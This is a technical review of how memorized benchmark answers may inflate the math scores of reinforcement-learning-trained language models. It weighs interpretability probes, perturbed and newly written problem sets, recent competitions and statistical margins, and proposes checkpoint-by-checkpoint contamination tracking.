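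### Correct answers from bad reasoning

A model can give a correct answer with poor working on a problem it seems not to remember, although such working is often taken as a sign of recall. Chen, He and Zhao studied problems that three small models solved less than 10% of the time before training. They called a problem unlearnable if the model produced at least one correct response during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. The table shows the percentage of hard problems in each group. The rows don't add up to 100 because the first two groups include only problems that behaved consistently across three runs.

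| Model | Learnable | Unlearnable | No correct response in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6 | 30.2 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2 | 16.7 | 47.2 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6 | 21.9 | 37.7 |

A shortage of correct responses does not seem to explain the gap between learnable and unlearnable problems. The gap remained when the researchers fixed every group at one correct response and seven wrong ones, reusing old correct responses where necessary. Loosening the clipping rule and removing the KL penalty made no difference either.

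They then had GPT-5-mini grade the reasoning in correct responses from 0 to 5, using 100 problems from each group. The reasoning was worst on the unlearnable problems, and the gap to the learnable ones widened during training. One unlearnable problem was to find the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and x, y and z are not negative. The left side is twice the larger of x + y and z, so the region is a prism with a triangular base of area 8 and a height of 4, and its volume is 32. The model described a flat square with some negative coordinates, calculated its area as 256, multiplied that by 1/8 without explanation, and got 32.

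It seems more likely that the model sometimes reached 32 by chance, in a different way each time, than that it remembered the answer and invented the steps. A model that had memorized the answer well would give it more than 10% of the time, and rewarding it should have made it more frequent. Chance successes would leave nothing consistent to reinforce. The researchers' finding that correct responses to unlearnable problems produced updates with little in common with those from other problems supports this explanation. Weak recall remains possible, because the problem comes from MATH, which has been public for years, and the researchers did not test whether the models could complete the questions from a partial prompt.

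Problems like these keep the reward low, so they could contribute to an early plateau at a low level, where the model solves the easy problems and doesn't improve on the rest, but not to the high plateau that widespread recall would produce.

### Looking for recall inside the model

Yan and colleagues looked for the mechanism of recall inside the model. They studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with rewards unrelated to correct reasoning, starting from the checkpoints that Shao and colleagues produced. They reasoned that if such training improves the score by bringing back memorized answers, something inside the model should change on leaked problems but not on clean ones.

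They found the first sign in perplexity, which they measured at the start of training with incorrect rewards and after 50, 100 and 150 steps. On MATH-500, the Qwen model's answers became more predictable while the full text became less so. For Llama3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, both became less predictable. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than the Qwen model, perplexity stayed high.

Yan and colleagues call this divergence the "Perplexity Paradox" and interpret it as the model giving up general language ability for a shortcut to stored answers. The divergence is suggestive, but any training that makes correct answers more likely should lower their perplexity, whether or not the model is recalling them. Qwen also solves far fewer LiveMathBench problems, so the perplexity of the answers there may have stayed high simply because the model couldn't solve the problems. A better control would be a new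 test on which the model starts with about the same accuracy as on MATH-500.

Yan and colleagues looked for the shortcut in the model's 28 layers, which process each token in turn. Each layer contains an MLP, a block of neurons where researchers often think a model stores facts. Copying MLP activations from the trained model into the original one recovered much of the trained model's accuracy up to layer 20, but recovery dropped sharply at layer 21. The internal states for suspected leaked problems also differed most from those for other problems at layers 18 to 20. Yan and colleagues conclude that these layers trigger the retrieval of a memorized answer and that layers 21 and 22 adapt the signal for the rest of the network.

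They tested this by restoring the original MLP weights in selected layers of the trained model. The table shows percent accuracy on the suspected leaked problems.

| Condition | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78 | 50 |
| Trained model | 98 | 88 |
| Trained model, layers 18–20 reset | 86 | 72 |
| Trained model, layers 21–22 reset | 92 | 78 |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500. Accuracy on problems the model had solved both before and after training hardly changed, and accuracy on the corresponding LiveMathBench problems stayed at 70% throughout.

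The case for layers 18 to 20 in particular is weaker than it looks, because that block has three layers and the other has two. Per layer, resetting the three-layer block lowered scores by 4 points on MATH-500 and 5.3 on MinervaMath, while resetting the two-layer block lowered them by 3 and 5. Mixing old and new weights may also lower accuracy by itself. When only layers 18 to 22 kept their trained weights, accuracy on the MinervaMath problems was 46%, compared with 50% before training.

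Yan and colleagues also scaled the activity of ten neurons in a layer up or down. At layer 18, this raised accuracy on the contaminated tests by 4.4 points or lowered it by 3.8. These effects are small, and they are hard to interpret because the selection favoured neurons that push the model toward the words of the correct answer. Scaling those neurons up should raise accuracy and scaling them down should lower it, even if the model had worked the answer out. The lack of a clear pattern on LiveMathBench is some evidence against this objection, although the model had fewer correct answers there to lose.

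A later version of the intervention damps neurons only when a probe at layer 19, which scores each question for signs of leakage, gives a higher score than it gives 99% of a set of control questions. The probe flagged 79 of 128 suspected MATH-500 problems and none of the 100 LiveMathBench problems or the 30 from AIME 2025. Damping the neurons turned 19 of the 128 correct answers into wrong ones.

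The probe clearly detects a difference between these MATH-500 problems and newer ones, but that difference could be memory or the benchmark's style and difficulty. Of the 79 problems the probe flagged, the model still solved at least 60 after the damping, so it either had another way to reach those answers or had never depended on the damped one.

### Did those problems really leak?

All of these experiments depend on how Yan and colleagues chose the leaked problems. They counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A problem could meet this criterion because training unlocked a memorized answer, but also because the model learned the answer format, recovered from a bad template or improved at mathematics.

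The numbers fit recovery from a bad template rather well. Wu and colleagues found that the chat template lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.6 points, or 108 problems. Yan and colleagues found 128 problems that went from wrong to right. The model may have been able to solve many of these all along, by whatever means, without the template.

The original model's score of 78% on this group supports the same conclusion, because by definition it should have been near zero. Either the evaluation conditions differed or the model's answers varied between attempts. In both cases, "wrong before training" does not mean that the model was unable to produce the correct answer.

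Scores on LiveMathBench also rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to format its solutions properly and showing ability it already had. The same could happen on MATH-500, since the definition of a leaked problem doesn't rule it out.

Yan and colleagues treat MinervaMath as contaminated, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of its 272 questions when given the first 60% of each. The model's completion rates on MinervaMath are also similar to those on LiveMathBench, the clean control, when it is given longer or shorter openings. The table shows the percentage of questions that the model completed exactly in Wu and colleagues' test.

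| Test | From the first 80% | From the first 40% |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8 | 39.2 |
| MinervaMath | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 5.0 | 0.0 |

Yet resetting layers 18 to 20 lowered the score by 16 points on MinervaMath and 12 on MATH-500. If those layers triggered the recall of memorized answers, the drop should be larger on MATH-500, which the model can recite.

The strongest evidence for Yan and colleagues' reading is a partial-prompt test they ran before and after training. After training, the model's continuations of the supposedly leaked MATH-500 questions were closer to the original text, but its continuations of LiveMathBench questions did not discernibly improve. Learning to box an answer wouldn't obviously make a model better at reciting questions. However, the result seems at odds with the finding that the full text became less predictable. Qwen3-8B, which the researchers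 also consider contaminated, also showed a weaker change and no comparable peak in the middle layers.

Researchers could test this better by choosing the leaked problems before training. They could compare MATH-500 problems that the base model completes word for word with equally difficult MATH-500 problems that it cannot complete. If resetting layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy only on the first group, the link between those layers and memory would be much more convincing.

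## What do rephrased and newly written problems reveal?

A model that solves a problem as published but fails once the numbers change may have been recalling the answer. The gap between its scores on the original and changed problems measures how much it depends on the exact wording and numbers, although a changed problem can also be harder. In tests from 2024 and 2025, some models lost a lot of accuracy on changed or new problems, while the strongest lost little unless the new version also needed a harder method. Researchers have mostly run these tests on finished models. No published study appears to have tracked the gap during a reinforcement learning run, which could show whether recall causes an early plateau.

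### Four ways to change a problem

The table shows four ways to test whether a model has memorized this MATH-500 problem: for how many integers n greater than 1 is 2^24 a perfect n-th power?

| Check | Example | Answer | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | In how many ways can 2^24 be written as a^n, with a and n positive integers and n greater than 1? | 7 | Numbers, method and answer |
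| Changed numbers | The original question with 2^36 | 8 | Wording and method |
| Changed condition | For how many integers n greater than 1 does 2^24 leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n? | 95 | Topic and some of the wording |
| New problem | Another number theory problem, written from scratch | Its own | Topic and difficulty, if the writer matches them |

A model can still recall the answer to a reworded problem if it has linked that answer to the problem's content rather than only to its exact wording. Yang and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning on reworded GSM8K questions. A small drop in accuracy after rewording therefore doesn't rule out recall.

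When only the numbers change, a model that remembers the method can still count the divisors of 36 and leave out 1. When the condition changes, the remembered method no longer works either. The model has to factor 2^24 − 1 into 3² × 5 × 7 × 13 × 17 × 241 and count its divisors, of which there are 96 including 1. This takes more work than counting the divisors of 24, so a drop in accuracy could come from the model's reliance on recall or from the added difficulty.

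Wholly new problems don't reuse the original problems' answers or solutions, but they can't be paired with individual originals. Researchers therefore have to compare average scores on the two sets and make sure the sets are equally hard.

The wrong answers are also worth recording. If a model answers 7 to the question about 2^36, it has given the answer to the original problem, which is better evidence of recall than an arbitrary mistake.

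### New names and new numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates whose names and numbers could be changed. They generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 tests of 100 questions. They kept the numbers close to the original range so the arithmetic would not get harder, and added conditions such as divisibility so the answers would be whole numbers.

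Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their scores on the generated versions. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would original questions that happened to have slightly easier numbers, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. Easier numbers alone would not readily explain why the drop on the generated versions was negligible for Llama3-8B and GPT-4o but larger for Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B.

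Changing only the names in a problem is close to rewording it, because the answer stays the same. The models' scores centred near their original GSM8K scores when only the names changed, fell when only the numbers changed, and fell further when both changed. A test that changed only the names would therefore have found little sign of contamination in these models.

Scores also varied across the 50 versions of the test, with the best and worst differing by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and by about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues interpret this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance alone could produce a spread that wide. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its score has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 tests would typically be about 18 points apart. A single altered version of a small test is therefore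 a noisy measure, and testing several versions of each problem is better.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that accuracy can fall sharply for reasons other than recall of answers. The researchers added a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Across models, accuracy fell by up to 65%. A model that had never seen GSM8K could make the same mistake, because the extra clause turns an easy problem into a trick question.

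### When the old method no longer works

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of change to the same 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. Twelve PhD students wrote a simple and a hard variant of each problem. The simple variant usually has different numbers, and the original method still solves it. The hard variant has a small change that makes the original method fail. Both variants have a different answer from the original.

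In one problem, ten people sit around a table and three are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 sets of three consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both of the others. Of the 720 ordered choices, 20 meet this condition, so the answer is 1/36.

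Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the hard variant correctly in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten failures, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. It may have recalled the original solution, or it may have missed that the order mattered, as a person could.

The original problems came from MATH's training set, which developers may train on openly, and from its test set. The table shows percent accuracy for five of the 18 models.

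| Model | Training set, original | Training set, simple change | Test set, original | Test set, simple change | Both sets, hard change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.1 | 35.4 | 24.3 | 26.1 | 10.0 |
| NuminaMath-7B-CoT | 51.2 | 44.5 | 33.0 | 33.9 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 59.1 | 50.0 | 58.3 | 53.9 | 27.2 |
| o1-mini | 93.9 | 93.3 | 94.8 | 97.4 | 78.5 |

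MetaMath-13B was six times as accurate on the training problems as on the test problems, but a simple change to the problems erased this advantage, which suggests that it came from recall. The change didn't lower accuracy on the test problems, so it hadn't made problems harder in general.

Llama's advantage on the training problems shrank by 11.5 points and NuminaMath's by 7.6. With 164 training problems and 115 test problems, the margin of error on these figures is about 11 points if a fifth of the results change between the original and the variant. Llama's decrease is barely outside that margin, and NuminaMath's is inside it.

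Qwen lost 9.1 points on the training problems and 4.3 on the test problems. The test set is not a clean comparison for Qwen, because its base version can complete more than half of MATH-500 from memory. Exposure to both sets would explain the drops, but so would the problems being harder with the new numbers.

Every model did worse on the hard variants than on the simple ones, including o1-mini, which dropped 16.5 points. Huang and colleagues say that the hard variants need more advanced skills, so the size of the drop does not measure recall. They examined 20 errors by hand and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization. By this they mostly mean applying a familiar technique without checking whether it fits, but in some cases the model gave the answer to the original problem, which was not in the prompt.

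The simple variants are the more useful test for early saturation, because a model that applies a learned technique to new numbers is doing what the reward was meant to encourage, even if it would fail when the technique no longer applies.

### Newly written grade-school problems

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested models on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that had never been published. They commissioned people to write the problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models.

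The researchers put most of their work into matching the difficulty of GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new one that took as many. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers threw out any problem on which the answers disagreed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the reviews. The researchers removed another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K.

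They tested the match in several ways:

- Nineteen people tried to pick the one new problem out of a group of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets. This is weak evidence, because models that old solve very few such problems.

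The models with the largest drops scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, whatever its size. With over 1,200 problems in each set, chance would shift the difference by about 3 points either way for a model with 80% accuracy, so the largest drops are real, but many of the small ones may be due to chance.

Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger gaps. The squared rank correlation was 0.36, which supports memorization as one cause but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Even the affected models could still reason. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but solved more than half of the new problems.

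The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Either their developers had removed GSM8K from the training data more carefully, or the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap between its scores, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, the absence of a gap does not show that a model's training data was clean. A model that can already solve these problems would reach high reward on them early in a reinforcement learning run, and any memorized answers would make little difference.

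Newly written tests can also become contaminated over time. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it by June 2025 at the latest, so models trained since then may have seen it.

### Competitions held in 2025 and 2026

Mathematics competitions publish new problems every year, on known dates. MathArena, a platform run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models within hours or days of a competition and flags any model released after it. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports results for over 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions held in 2025.

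They also compared models' scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. One year's problems can be easier than another's, so they used human results to convert scores between years. A model whose 2025 score would give it a certain rank among human contestants should reach about the same rank on the 2024 problems. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this predicts, and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, scored about 40 points higher. The differences were much smaller on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), which is less widely used as a benchmark. The method assumes that when problems are easier for people, they are easier for models to a similar degree.

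A new competition can contain problems that have already appeared online in a similar form. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found such versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems. The first AIME problem resembles a Quora question about which bases b make b + 7 a divisor of 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, both can be solved by listing the divisors of 56.

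The researchers say the matches are mostly easier problems and do not affect the overall results. The matches could matter more for a weak model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only 5 of the 30 problems in Wu and colleagues' tests, so familiar problems could account for its entire score. But it would probably solve the easiest problems first even if it had never seen them.

MathArena's May 2026 paper, *Beyond Benchmarks*, adds AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026, but leading models had already saturated competitions of this kind. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the paper, scored 98% even on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad, which requires full proofs. A model that solves nearly all the new problems has little room to do better on ones it has memorized, so comparing its scores on old and new problems is no longer informative. The competitions remain useful for testing the small models used in most RLVR studies.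 DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for example, scored 20% on AIME 2025.

To test stronger models, MathArena makes new problems from recent research papers and updates them monthly. A language model drafts the questions and checks, among other things, that the answers don't follow from earlier work, and then a person reviews the questions. The tested models can't search the web, because they could find the source paper. GPT-5.5 scored 74% on research-level questions.

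Developers have also moved to newer competitions. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Korean company SK Telecom, gives results for AIME 2026 and the first round of the 2026 Korean Mathematical Olympiad. It also uses Apex, a set of 12 problems from 2025 competitions that no leading model could solve when MathArena chose them. A model that does well on AIME 2024 and badly on Apex is not necessarily contaminated, because MathArena chose the Apex problems for their difficulty.

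*USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, notes that HMMT February 2026 reduces the risk of contamination only for models whose training data is older than the competition. Similarly, AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, so it is a clean test for Qwen2.5 but may not be one for a model trained in 2026.

The reinforcement learning data needs a separate check. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) compares 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026 with the training set from *DAPO* and finds that 53 overlap. Removing these and two others leaves 2 of the 30 problems from 2022 and 4 of the 30 from 2023, but all 60 from 2024 and 2025.

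This split could help to separate high scores caused by pretraining from those caused by reinforcement learning on the same problems. A Qwen2.5 model trained on the *DAPO* set would practise most of the 2022 and 2023 problems during the run. It could have seen the 2024 problems only in pretraining, and the 2025 problems in neither stage. A high score on 2024 alone would point to pretraining, if the years are equally difficult.

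### The margin of error on 30 problems

A single AIME is too small to detect moderate recall. If a model solves half of n problems, the standard error of its score is:

standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

A score of 50% on 30 problems has a standard error of 9.1 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 18 points either way. The difference between scores from two years has a margin of about 25 points. For any one model, an unexpected advantage of 10 to 20 points on AIME 2024 could therefore be due to chance, but QwQ-32B-Preview's 40-point advantage is unlikely to be.

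Sampling more responses per problem reduces uncertainty less than it appears to. MathArena takes four responses per problem and gives a margin of 8.9 points for a score of 50%, which treats the 120 responses as independent. But *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses problems as the unit for its significance tests, because repeated responses do not add new problems to the test. If a model always solves or always fails a given problem, four responses contain no more information than one. The true margin for predicting performance on other problems of the same kind is between 9 and 18 points.

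Testing on more problems is the better remedy. AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and the February HMMTs from the same two years together contain 123 problems, which cuts the standard error to 4.5 points. Pairing each problem with an altered version also helps, because differences in difficulty between problems then cancel out.

### A worked comparison

In a hypothetical example, a researcher takes 200 problems from a reinforcement learning set and writes two variants of each, one reworded and one with new numbers and a new answer. A model solves 180 of the originals, 176 of the reworded problems and 130 of those with new numbers.

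The 2-point drop after rewording is small enough to be chance, and it is also weak evidence about recall, for the reasons given above. The drop after changing the numbers is 25 points. The model fails 56 of the 180 problems it solved as written, and it solves 6 that it failed before.

McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results like these, uses only the problems whose result changed. With b problems lost and c gained, the statistic is:

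χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (56 − 6)² / (56 + 6) ≈ 40

If the new numbers made no difference, losses and gains would be equally likely, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A value of 40 practically rules out chance, but it doesn't show why the model did worse.

To estimate the effect of difficulty, the researcher gives the same problems to a control model that has not seen the originals. The control model's accuracy drops by 8 points. Subtracting those 8 points from the 25-point drop leaves 17 points that may reflect recall. If the control model failed 26 problems it had solved in their original form and solved 10 it had failed, the margin of error on the 17 points is about 9, so the data are consistent with anything from about 8 to 26 points.

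The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **The new numbers are equally troublesome for both models.** Suppose the control's accuracy fell from 60% to 52%, a loss of about 13% of what it could solve. The same proportional loss would cost the other model 12 points instead of 8, leaving 13 for recall.
- **The control has not seen the originals.** If it has, part of its own drop is recall, and 17 points is too low.
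- **The tested model has not seen the altered problems.** Exposure to similar variants would hide some of the recall.
- **The checker handles both versions equally well.** If a new number turns a whole-number answer into an awkward fraction, the checker may reject correct responses.
- **Random variation between attempts is small.** Running the originals twice would show how many results change without any alteration.

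The 17 points also reflect only recalled answers. A model that has memorized the solution method can apply it to the new numbers, so this kind of memorization looks like skill on the test.

### Repeating the comparison during training

A single comparison at the end of a run cannot show when the gap appeared. Yan and colleagues came closest to tracking recall over time when they measured perplexity at four points in a run with incorrect rewards. Researchers could track recall through accuracy by scoring pairs of original and altered problems at several checkpoints.

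They would choose the problems at random before the run and keep the altered versions out of training. They would also hold back some original problems from the same source, along with their altered versions. The model could have seen these originals in pretraining, but it is not trained on them during the run. The table extends the hypothetical example to 200 pairs of each kind, with accuracy in percent.

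| Step | Training problems, as written | Training problems, new numbers | Held-back problems, as written | Held-back problems, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 35 | 45 | 36 |
| 50 | 80 | 58 | 78 | 58 |
| 120 (saturation) | 90 | 65 | 84 | 65 |
| 300 | 90 | 66 | 84 | 66 |

By step 50, the gap between original and altered problems has grown from 10 to 22 points on the training problems and from 9 to 20 points on the held-back ones. Memorization during the run cannot explain the increase on the held-back problems, because the model never trained on them. More likely, the model learned the answer format and could then state answers it had memorized in pretraining.

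At saturation, the gap is 25 points on the training problems and 19 on the held-back ones. Subtracting the control model's 8-point gap leaves 17 and 11. The 11 points would reflect pretraining recall, and the 6-point difference would reflect answers learned during the run. But the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points, so 200 pairs are too few to establish it. With 1,000 pairs of each kind, the margin would be a little over 4.

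Accuracy rose by 45 points on the training problems and by 30 points on altered versions of them. Recall could therefore explain at most about 15 points of the rise in the reward curve. The rest came from learning the format, getting better at mathematics, or both.

With 200 pairs, a gap at saturation is evidence of recall if it exceeds the control's gap by more than about 9 points. The saturation is premature only if accuracy on the altered problems is also well below the training reward and no longer rising, as in the table after step 120. If that accuracy were still rising, the model would still be learning despite its flat reward.

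Neither result would show that recall made the reward flatten sooner. Showing this would require the model to reach full reward earlier on problems it solves only as written than on those it solves in both versions. The control model should have similar accuracy on the two groups, because reward would also level off early on problems that are easy for other reasons.

Scoring all 800 versions eight times at four checkpoints takes 25,600 responses, only as many as Rahman and colleagues' runs generated in 50 of their 496 training steps. The researchers should use the same prompt format and temperature as for the reward. At step 0, they should also score the questions without a chat template, since the template can hide recall until the model adapts to it.

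In their October 2026 review, Gupta and Joshi advise researchers to report "post-cutoff benchmarks and a contamination probe", results for individual problems, and both the final and the best checkpoint. Results for individual problems matter because averages can hide large changes. In one study they cite, models trained on self-generated rewards lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

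A new benchmark keeps contamination from inflating the test score, but the reinforcement learning problems may still be contaminated. To investigate early saturation, researchers would also have to run the contamination probe on those problems.
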